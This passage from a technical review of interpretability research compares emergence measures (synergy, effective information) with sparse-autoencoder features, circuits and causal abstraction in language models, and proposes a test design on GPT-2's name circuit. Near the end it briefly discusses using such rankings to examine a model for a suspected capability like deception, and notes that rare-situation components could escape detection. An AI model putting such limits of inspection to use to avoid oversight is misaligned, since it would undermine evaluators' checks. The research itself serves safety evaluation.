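Here *h* is the residual stream, *t* is the token where the change occurs, and *t′* is the token where its effect appears. Multiplying *J* by the matrix that converts final-layer activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A vector with a large component along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at some point. The "J-space" contains the activations that can be written as a sum of a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights.

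Gurnee and colleagues intervened on these directions much as other researchers patch latents. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" component for the "ant" component, the model answered "6". Such swaps changed the answer as intended on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

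Across 90 such questions, they also split an independently obtained vector for the intermediate concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the inside part worked on 61% of questions, though it made up only about 10–15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, or 6% when they held the J-space fixed. This is strong evidence that the directions are the right variables for this kind of reasoning, and the synergistic core lacks evidence of this sort.

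The J-space acts as a workspace only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model's layers. In earlier layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and in later layers, the directions mainly encode the next token. Several statistics change at similar depths, such as how many tokens in a row the same concept stays at the top of the lens.

Most of these statistics come from the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a workspace in the early layers. They therefore ran a test that does not depend on the lens, in which they fed the model a blend of two country names and followed the activation through the layers. In the early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 it jumped to one country or the other.

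In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, also describe the J-space as occupying a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary is not an independent measurement. They wrote it after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey about the Anthropic report, which was changing partly in response to their questions.

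The synergistic core and the workspace occur at similar depths. Both are weak in the first layers and the last few, and both teams associate the middle layers with reasoning. No published study seems to have tested whether they overlap, and similar depth is poor evidence that they do, because the workspace band covers 54% of the layers. If the most synergistic quarter of a model's layers were centred on its midpoint, that quarter would run from 37.5% to 62.5% of the model's depth and fall almost entirely within the band, whatever either method had detected.

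The two structures are also different kinds of objects. The core is a set of heads, while the J-space is a set of directions that many heads and multilayer perceptrons can read and write. Heads in the core might write to the J-space, read from it, or do neither.

A ranking based on norms would also reflect little of what a head wrote to the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variance of the activations. If a head's output had the same proportions and the workspace part were at right angles to the rest, removing that part would shorten the output by at most about 5%. This estimate applies a measurement of the residual stream to individual heads, and the proportions might be quite different for a head that specialises in the workspace.

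A similar pattern of damage would be a better reason to suspect a connection. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token across a range of layers, excluding those for words the model was about to say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did well on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a passage, but it did badly on two-step reasoning, translation and writing sonnets. Removing the directions also hurt direct answers to maths word problems much more than answers with written working, perhaps because the model could write down intermediate results.

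If the synergistic heads are the ones that maintain the workspace, damaging them should produce the same split, with large losses on two-step reasoning and little effect on classification. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested accuracy only on MATH, where a loss could come from damage either to the workspace or to something else that mathematics requires.

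## Repeat runs: whether either method gives one answer

Testing whether the synergistic heads maintain the workspace, or whether any macrovariable matches a feature, requires a definite result from each method, and neither reliably gives one. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) twice on the same activations produces two different dictionaries, and applying two accepted definitions of synergy can produce two different rankings. An overlap of 40% between the methods would be poor if each gave the same answer every time, but good if an SAE overlapped only 40% with its own rerun.

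### Two dictionaries from the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. Because latents have no fixed order, an algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. It did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

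The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. Comparing more runs turned up further matches only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automated test.

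Smaller SAE dictionaries repeat better across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), SAEs with different seeds matched on 91.8% of latents at a size of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The number of matching latents still rose from 470 to 17,856, so the larger dictionaries contained more repeatable directions as well as many more unrepeatable ones. Size may not explain all of the last drop, because the largest SAEs also had 64 active latents instead of 32, and Paulo and Belrose found that more active latents lower the overlap.

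The type of SAE matters too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs. This figure is probably higher because the dictionary was smaller and the matching rule was looser, comparing only decoder directions. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then compared SAE types with roughly 60 active latents each.

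| SAE type | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |

The most repeatable type of SAE reconstructs the activations least well. Longer training makes TopK SAEs more stable, but about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that often fewer than 50% of features stay the same across seeds. That fits the large TopK dictionaries, but not the ReLU ones in this table.

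### What the unstable latents have in common

Unstable latents matter less to the model than stable ones. They fire less often and tend to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the unstable ones firing less often.

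Individual unstable latents change direction from run to run, but together they span much the same region of activation space every time. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, of which 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With 20 directions in two dimensions, an SAE can describe the plane in many nearly equivalent ways. This may also explain much of the instability in real models, though the artificial example cannot prove it.

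Ψ can identify a subspace but not the directions inside it. In crowded regions, SAEs also find the subspace but not a fixed set of directions. The two methods could therefore agree on such a region even if no SAE latent matched any component of the macrovariable.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share of latents fell sharply, yet automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Readable latents are therefore weak evidence of learned structure unless they also reappear in repeat runs.

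That check works only if the runs start independently. Archetypal SAEs tie their directions to the data, and *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes their reported stability to a decoder initialisation that the runs shared. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which could inflate matches between those dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, kept the training data in the same order across runs, so SAEs trained on different text would probably agree less than these figures suggest.

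Researchers can make SAEs more repeatable. *Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1, which made dictionaries of about 65,000 latents more similar across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, but the method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

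### Latents that track a property without affecting the output

A latent could reappear in every run and still not be a variable that the model uses. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, using two-layer transformers trained on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and a fragment of English. They wrote the rules of each language, so they knew which properties a good latent might track. SAEs on the first layer's output found such latents. In the arithmetic language, one was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. In the English fragment, another was active only on adjectives.

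Menon and colleagues then fixed these latents at chosen values while the model generated text. Given an arithmetic sequence that needed four more expressions, the model produced four whether the latent was set to its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum. Changing the adjective latent had essentially no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences. The arithmetic model must keep some kind of count, since more than 99% of its outputs were valid. Other directions probably also carry the count, so changing one latent leaves enough of it intact.

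The training recipe also had a very large effect. Menon and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checked how often the output was still valid. On the arithmetic language, TopK SAEs kept 99.9% of outputs valid without normalisation, but none when both inputs and reconstructions were normalised. SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the type that repeats best on GPT-2, consistently failed to find interpretable latents here, so an SAE can evidently be repeatable without being informative.

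These are tiny models, and the null result does not extend to every latent. Marks and colleagues selected the latents in the Pythia-70M subject-verb circuits for their estimated effect on the output. But there is no reason to expect an emergence measure computed from the network's dynamics to pick out a latent that only tracks a property, so a mismatch with such a latent would not be evidence against the measure.

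### The many explanations of one XOR network

Researchers test circuits by intervention, so circuits might be more definite than dictionaries. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which predates the benchmark of ten simulated systems. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, computes XOR perfectly. They counted the explanations that meet the usual standards of interpretability research.

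In one search, Méloux and colleagues started from the network, testing each subnetwork with everything else removed. They found 85 that still gave the right answer on all the validation data. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate so that the labels were consistent from layer to layer. The circuits had an average of 536 valid labellings each, 45,543 in total.

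The ambiguity can arise even in a single neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two on-off inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. To read it as a gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes the neuron an OR gate, and one between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Mutual information would not settle the choice, because with random inputs both gates carry 0.81 bits about the inputs.

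The other search started from two candidate algorithms. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "one input is on without the other", and the two versions have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, at least one for each algorithm.

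The median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

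These counts probably overstate the number of different explanations. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new one. The tests were also lenient about the neurons that an explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every excluded part, which is close to the left-out test in the later benchmark. They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each predicts and controls the behaviour. That may be good enough for steering a model, but it is less satisfactory for a comparison with an emergence ranking, which could match one valid circuit and miss another. Even in GPT-2 small, the 26-head circuit for "Mary" and the smaller version without backup heads each did better on a different test.

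### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

Both searches assigned whole neurons to variables. In larger models, researchers usually allow a variable to occupy a direction or subspace instead. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The interchange test then swaps those numbers instead of the activations and converts the result back to activations. If the map is linear, the swap tests whether each variable has its own directions.

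Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions suggest why. Different inputs have to produce different activations, and the activations have to be able to produce every possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore recover the input from the activations and compute what the algorithm's variables should be. After a swap, it can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the map itself can perform the computation that the test is meant to detect in the network.

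The experiments support this. Earlier researchers had demonstrated the linear method on a small task about whether pairs of objects are equal. On the same task, non-linear maps reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights. With these more powerful maps, the first layer was also no longer easier to align than the others, so a finding about where the network computes had depended on the choice of map. On the "Mary" task, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% IIA with randomly initialised Pythia language models. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

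Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the proof, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

One of their results suggests a partial answer. The map needed for perfect IIA became less complex as the Pythia models trained, so a map's simplicity can reveal learned structure even when its accuracy cannot. An untrained copy of the network gives a baseline, as it does for SAEs.

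An earlier dispute suggests another defence. Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions on a subspace can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found by the linear method still allow prediction and control. That is a reasonable reply for the linear method, but an unrestricted map also predicts the result of every swap, even in a network with random weights. Prediction and control therefore cannot be the only standard if the aim is to learn what the network computes.

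The same problem could affect emergence methods. The Neural Information Squeezer of Zhang and Liu also uses a reversible non-linear network to turn a system's state into a macrovariable. If researchers applied it to a language model and then used another flexible map to compare the macrovariable with an algorithm's variable, any match might result only from the flexibility of the two maps.

### Disagreement among definitions of redundancy

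Emergence measures, by contrast, vary because researchers can choose different formulas. The same formula applied to the same probabilities gives the same number. Partial information decomposition (PID) needs a rule for redundancy. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 proposed rules and report no consensus on which is best.

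For two sources, Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, describe exactly how far the proposals can differ if no part of the decomposition is negative. Let *C* be the information in the first source, plus the information in the second, minus the information in both together. Then

$$\mathrm{Red}=\max(0,C)+\delta,\qquad \mathrm{Syn}=\max(0,-C)+\delta$$

Ordinary mutual information fixes *C*, so every definition agrees on the difference between redundancy and synergy. The definitions disagree only on δ, which Van Santen and colleagues call the overlap. A larger δ means less unique information and more of both redundancy and synergy. δ is zero in an information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi, a method for ranking features by importance, and as large as possible under minimum mutual information (MMI), the rule used in the ranking of attention heads.

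The AND gate from the discussion of synergy shows how large the disagreement is. Each input alone carries 0.31 bits and the two together carry 0.81, so *C* is −0.19.

| Definition | Redundancy (bits) | Unique to each input (bits) | Synergy (bits) | Synergy as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 23% |
| *I*-dep, based on maximum-entropy models | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 33% |
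| MMI | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 | 62% |

Under Hi-Fi, most of the information comes from the inputs separately, while under MMI most of it is synergy. Van Santen and colleagues consider both extremes defensible for this gate, because the three mutual informations don't determine whether the 0.31 bits in each input are the same information. Riedl and Rosas's synergy value, also 0.31 bits, lies between the two extremes.

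The choice of definition can also reverse a ranking. If the output of a second pair of sources is their XOR, with an error 15% of the time, neither source alone carries any information about the output, so every definition without negative parts gives 0.39 bits of synergy. This pair is more synergistic than the AND gate under Hi-Fi and less synergistic under MMI. The ranking of attention heads also subtracts a rank for redundancy, which might cancel some of these reversals. Repeating the ranking with another definition would show how many remain.

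Neither extreme is right in general. In both of the following systems, each source carries 1 bit about the target and the two together carry 2. In the first, the sources are independent random bits and the target is a copy of both. In the second, the sources share one bit, each also has a private random bit, and the target consists of the shared bit and the XOR of the private ones. Intuitively, the first system has no redundancy or synergy and the second has 1 bit of each. Hi-Fi gives no redundancy or synergy for either system, and MMI gives 1 bit of each for both, because they use only the three information totals, which are the same in the two systems. BROJA, a definition named after its five inventors' initials, and *I*-dep give the intuitive answer for both.

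However, BROJA and *I*-dep give a full decomposition only for two sources, and Barrett showed that BROJA, among other definitions, reduces to MMI for Gaussian variables with a single target.

### Three or more sources

With more than two sources, some reasonable requirements contradict each other. Suppose two sources are independent random bits, the third is their XOR, and the target is a copy of all three. Each source carries 1 bit about the target. Any two sources are independent and together determine the target, so we would expect no redundancy between them. The decomposition then has to include 3 bits from the sources separately, but the target contains only 2 bits, so some other part must be negative.

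Liardi and colleagues show that any definition meeting the basic requirements for a PID must lack at least one of three properties: every part is non-negative, independent sources have no redundancy when the target is a copy of them, and relabelling the target's values changes nothing. MMI lacks the second, which is why it can assign synergy to unrelated attention heads. Other definitions allow negative parts, which some of their inventors interpret as misinformation.

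Hi-Fi has a related problem with more than two sources. Van Santen and colleagues tested random distributions with three or four sources and found that zero overlap for all pairs of source groups at once was impossible in 21% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of distribution. The ranking of attention heads avoids these difficulties only because it considers nothing larger than pairs.

### Near-ties in effective information

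Effective information (EI) has a single formula once the researcher has chosen the interventions, but small changes in the transition probabilities can still change which partition has the highest EI. In the leaky chain, merging states 1, 2 and 3 gives about 0.001 bits more EI than merging only 2 and 3. If states 2 and 3 move to state 4 with probabilities of 0.105 and 0.21 instead of 0.1 and 0.2, merging only 2 and 3 gives the higher EI, 0.753 bits compared with 0.750. A researcher who estimates the probabilities from data would need more than ten thousand observed moves out of state 2 to distinguish 0.105 from 0.1 reliably. Two samples from the same system could therefore easily give different macrovariables.

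Binned activations from a neural network would have many more states than this chain, and far fewer observations of each. *Engineering Emergence* partly avoids the problem by reporting the gain at every contributing scale instead of only the best one. Rerunning the search on resampled data would show which scales persist.

### How much agreement to expect

The seed studies give a benchmark for comparing emergence measures with SAEs. If a measure selected 100 latents from one of the Pythia 160M dictionaries without regard to their stability, about 42 would have a counterpart in the second dictionary. A measure that matched 40% of an SAE's latents would therefore agree with it about as well as two SAEs trained with different seeds agree with each other, while one that matched 5% would clearly disagree. The benchmark would be higher for a measure that favoured frequent latents, which tend to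 reappear, and for small dictionaries, where agreement between seeds is around 90%.

No similar percentage is available for circuits. Méloux and colleagues counted valid explanations but did not report how many neurons the 85 circuits share. The overlap matters because circuits that share most of their parts would be a much smaller problem than circuits that share none. For causal abstraction, the level of agreement depends on which maps are allowed. Agreement is automatic if the maps are unrestricted, so an IIA is informative only when reported with the type of map and the result for an untrained network.

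For two sources, synergy measures give the same value for synergy minus redundancy but different values for synergy itself. A finding that two heads are more synergistic than redundant about a given target therefore holds for every definition without negative parts. However, a ranking of head pairs by synergy may hold only for the definition that produced it, so a comparison of that ranking with a circuit would also be uncertain.

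## Designing a direct comparison

No published study appears to have computed an emergence ranking for a trained model and compared it with a complete circuit, a dictionary of SAE latents or a causal abstraction of the same model. The closest study measured synergy and redundancy inside a known circuit. Researchers could do most of this comparison with existing methods, but the result would be hard to interpret without the right baselines.

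### Synergy scores inside the name circuit

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, took ten attention heads from the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. They measured the model's loss *L* (its prediction error) when only some of the ten heads keep their real outputs and the rest receive values from a reference set. Ten heads give 1,024 such subsets, and they ran them all. For two heads *i* and *j*, and any set *C* of other heads that stay on, they compared how much head *i* lowers the loss when *j* is on with how much it does when *j* is off. Writing *C* + *i* for the set *C* with head *i* added, the difference is

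$$\Delta_{ij}(C)=\big[L(C+j)-L(C+i+j)\big]-\big[L(C)-L(C+i)\big]$$

If the two heads hold the same one-bit answer, either one alone removes the whole loss, and Δ is −1 bit. If the answer is the XOR of their bits, only the two together remove it, and Δ is +1 bit. The largest positive Δ over all choices of *C* is the pair's synergy, and the size of the most negative Δ is its redundancy.

These labels agree with the information-theoretic ones, unlike those in the sycophancy study by Jain and colleagues. Varying *C* also reveals interactions that a purely pairwise measure misses. For example, if the answer is the XOR of three heads' bits, Δ for any two of them is 0 when the third is off and 1 bit when it is on.

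Aghilar and colleagues report that the method separates redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs, which fits the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned. One name mover, head 6 in layer 9, made the prediction worse in at least one combination with the others. But all ten heads came from the circuit, so the experiment tests whether the scores fit known roles but doesn't test whether they can find the circuit. A measure that gave high scores to heads throughout the model could have done as well. The score is also a change in loss under intervention, so the result doesn't directly apply to effective information (EI), Ψ or the synergy ranking from integrated information decomposition (ΦID).

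*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports redundancy among three heads in GPT-2's first layer. Its score for a pair of heads equals the mutual information between them, which is never negative, so the score can't distinguish synergistic pairs from redundant ones.

### Fixing the units, the target and the formula

GPT-2 small is the obvious model for a full comparison because many researchers have studied its name circuit. The micro-units would be its 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Some heads act at the second "John" and others at the end of the sentence. Recording each head only where Wang and colleagues found it active would use knowledge of the circuit, so the recordings have to cover every head at every position.

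Whether GPT-2 small succeeds on a prompt is a poor target for the decomposition, because the model scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, which leaves only 0.06 bits of uncertainty. The stricter criterion in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, under which accuracy is 79.7%, leaves 0.73 bits. The order of the two names is a better target than either, because it has a full bit of uncertainty in a balanced set of prompts and the model demonstrably uses it.

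Wang and colleagues found that the heads that steer attention away from "John" carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first appeared. When they patched the earlier heads that supply these signals, changing the position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the steering heads, while changing the names but keeping the position had less than 8%. An emergence search might find a two-valued variable for whether the repeated name came first or second, and these results already give that variable causal support.

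Researchers also have to choose a formula for combining synergy and redundancy into one score per head. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rank heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, then subtract the ranks. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the averages. If redundancy varied by up to 1 bit across a model's heads and synergy by up to 0.01 bits, the second formula would rank heads almost entirely by redundancy, while the first would give both equal weight.

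The comparison could be run in 24 ways, because there are two formulas, three redundancy rules, two time steps (the next generated token or a later layer) and two ways of summarising a head's output. If each analysis had a 5% chance of matching the circuit by luck, and they were independent, the chance of at least one match would be 71%. Real analyses would overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. Whoever computes the ranking should therefore choose one main analysis before seeing the list of circuit heads, and report the others as robustness checks. Riedl and Rosas also recommend such checks, and cite an experiment on groups of AI agents that used three targets and two redundancy rules.

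### The overlap expected by chance

The published ranking treats the most synergistic quarter of heads as the core, which would be 36 heads in GPT-2 small. If the 36 had nothing to do with the 26 heads in the name circuit, the average overlap would be

$$36\times\frac{26}{144}=6.5,\qquad \text{SD}=\sqrt{6.5\times\frac{118}{144}\times\frac{108}{143}}\approx 2.0$$

An overlap of 10 or more would happen by chance 7% of the time, and one of 11 or more 2.6% of the time.

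This baseline wrongly assumes that circuit heads are equally likely to be in any layer. In Wang and colleagues' diagram of the circuit, half of the heads are in the last three layers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the positions of the main groups.

| Layers | Circuit heads | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 5 of 60 | Detect a repeated name, copy information from the previous word |
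| 5–8 | 8 of 48 | Locate the repetition, steer attention away from it |
| 9–11 | 13 of 36 | Copy the remaining name, act as backups, write against the answer |

A ranking that picked the last three layers would contain 13 circuit heads, more than three standard deviations above 6.5. The right baseline keeps the number of selected heads in each layer fixed and shuffles which heads they are. If the ranking selects *m* heads in a layer that contains *k* circuit heads, the expected number of chance matches in that layer is *mk*/12, and the expected total is the sum over layers. The table shows how this baseline changes the interpretation of an overlap of 10.

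| Position of the 36 selected heads | Expected overlap | SD | An overlap of 10 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer (no matching) | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 SDs above |
| Six in each of layers 3–8 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 SDs above |
| Six in each of layers 6–11 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 SDs above |

The same overlap could therefore be strong evidence of a correspondence or no evidence at all. If GPT-2 small has its synergistic heads in its middle layers, as newer models do, a comparison with the unmatched baseline would understate a real correspondence.

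The cut-off at a quarter is arbitrary, and a measure that uses the full ranking avoids it. One such measure pairs each circuit head with every non-circuit head in the same layer, which gives 226 pairs, and takes the share in which the circuit head ranks higher. A random ranking would average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.07. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) evaluates a different method in a similar way, by reporting the median rank of known heads over 100 prompts. It also runs matched control sentences with no repeated name. An emergence ranking needs the same control, because if a head scores equally high on both kinds of sentence, the name task probably isn't what makes it synergistic.

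### Comparing partitions and latents

An EI search returns groups of units or states, so its result needs an index for comparing groupings. The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs of heads that both groupings put together and corrects for chance:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{n_{AB}-n_An_B/n}{\tfrac12(n_A+n_B)-n_An_B/n}$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *n_A* and *n_B* are the numbers of pairs that groupings A and B each place in the same group, and *n_AB* is the number that both do. Identical groupings have an index of 1, and random ones average 0. The 26 circuit heads make 325 pairs, and 48 of those pairs fall within one of the seven classes that Wang and colleagues defined. A search that found the same classes but merged the name movers with their backups would score 0.76.

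The chance correction doesn't remove the effect of depth. Grouping the 26 heads by layer, with no information about function, scores 0.31 because heads with the same role are often in the same layer. An EI search would therefore need to score above 0.31, not just above 0.

The simplest way to compare a macrovariable with an SAE latent is to compute their correlation over prompts. Suppose the macrovariable is 1 on half of the prompts, and the latent is on for 40% of prompts, all within that half. Their correlation is 0.82. The match is partial because the macrovariable is always 1 when the latent is on, but can be 0 or 1 when the latent is off.

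A large dictionary will always contain some latent that correlates with a given variable. With 24,576 unrelated latents and 200 prompts, the highest correlation would be about 0.3 by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the latent on one set of prompts and report its correlation on another.

Correlation can't show that the two are the same variable, so the next step is an interchange intervention. It uses two prompts with opposite name orders and replaces the latent's value in one run with its value from the other. If the latent represents the order, the macrovariable should switch, and the answer should change as the high-level algorithm predicts. In the sentence about Mary and John, setting the latent to indicate that the repeated name came first should steer the name movers away from "Mary" and toward "John". A second intervention replaces the activations with others from the same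 macrostate, which should leave the answer unchanged. The same test on an untrained copy of GPT-2 gives the baseline.

### Interventions on the selected heads

A match in location also needs causal support, and the standard method complicates this. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two versions of activation patching. "Noising" runs the model on the original prompt and gives one head the output it had on an altered prompt. "Denoising" runs the altered prompt and restores one head's original output. Their results differ by an interaction term:

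$$\mathrm{INT}=Y(a)-Y(a',M(a))-Y(a,M(a'))+Y(a')$$

*Y* is the model's output, *a* is the original prompt, *a′* is the altered prompt, and *M* is the head's output. The term is the part of the head's effect that depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

On the name task, noising and denoising rank GPT-2 small's heads almost identically when the altered prompt only swaps the names, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When the altered prompt contains three unrelated names, the correlation falls to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it is 0.15. An emergence ranking that had a correlation of 0.5 with one of these scores would therefore agree with it about as well as the other score does. The two methods also miss different heads, since noising gives low scores to the backup name movers and denoising gives scores near zero to heads that detect the repetition.

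Removing more heads can do less damage. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads and lowered the gap between the two names' scores by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by about 4.7. Selected heads should therefore be compared only with groups of the same size from the same layers.

The interaction term (INT) is not equivalent to a measure of synergy. If the output is on only when both the head and the rest of the model are on (an AND gate), INT is +1. If the output is on when either is on (an OR gate), INT is −1. With random inputs, both gates have the same information decomposition, so even an ideal synergy measure could not predict the sign of INT. Compiled networks are useful elsewhere because their algorithm is known, but they would be of little help here, since Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of the 129 programs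 in one benchmark.

The most informative heads to ablate would be those with high synergy scores that are missing from the circuit. Some of them may belong in it. In Wang and colleagues' adversarial test, the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the model's original performance, so the circuit is probably incomplete. If removing these heads hurts the name task more than removing other heads outside the circuit from the same layers, the ranking has picked out heads that circuit analysis missed.

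### Other seeds and other models

A match in one model could be an accident of its random starting weights. Repeating the experiment requires training copies of GPT-2 small from other seeds and finding the circuit again in each one. Head numbers are arbitrary, so head 6 in layer 9 may do different things in different copies, and researchers would have to compare heads by role and depth.

Comparing different model families offers another test. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) measure whether two models solve a task in the same way without working out how either does it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether one model's internal representations are harder to map onto the other model's than onto those of its own variants. A score of 1 means the two can't be told apart.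 On the name task, earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

An emergence measure that responds to the algorithm should give similar profiles within each model family and different profiles across families. If GPT-2 and Pythia had the same profile, the measure would more likely be responding to depth or architecture.

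### What each result would mean

The case for using emergence measures to locate capabilities would be strong if circuit heads ranked higher on these measures than other heads in the same layer on several tasks, the result held in other seeds, and ablation confirmed it. The measures could then make it much faster to search for interactions between heads, since a reliable shortlist of 36 out of 144 heads would cut the number of pairs to test from 10,296 to 630.

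A failure on the name circuit alone would be inconclusive. The same-layer measure has a standard deviation of 0.07 for this circuit, so a true value of 0.55 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Five independent circuits of similar size would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.03. A result near 0.50 across these circuits, under several redundancy rules, would count against the method. Circuits that share heads would provide less evidence than the same number of independent circuits. A match would also be inconclusive if it appeared under only one redundancy rule or disappeared once the baseline accounted for depth.

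Even if synergy measures work, the overlap test could also fail because it assumes that circuit heads are synergistic. Many heads in the name circuit duplicate one another. Eight are backups, and two kinds of head supply the position signal. A good measure should rank these as redundant, which would pull the circuit's average down toward chance. The heads that steer attention combine two signals, so they are better candidates for high synergy. A comparison should therefore also test whether the ranking separates roles inside the circuit, as Aghilar and colleagues did, but it should include heads from outside the circuit.

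This would fit the view that the methods are complementary, with synergy indicating where the model combines information and features indicating what information it combines. That view can be tested. If it is right, the most synergistic heads should be those whose output depends on several latents jointly, and ablating them should hurt tasks that combine facts more than tasks that only copy one. Riedl and Rosas distinguish detecting synergy from localising it, identifying its causal role, controlling behaviour through it and predicting behaviour from it. Evidence that the methods are complementary would have to establish at least synergy's causal role.

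A shortlist could help safety evaluators decide which parts of a model to examine for a suspected capability, such as deception, but it couldn't show that the capability is absent. A shortlist of 36 heads that contained 18 of the 26 in a circuit would be statistically impressive, but it would still miss eight. A ranking computed on ordinary prompts could also miss components that become active only in rare situations, which often matter most for safety.

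### Scale-aware interpretability

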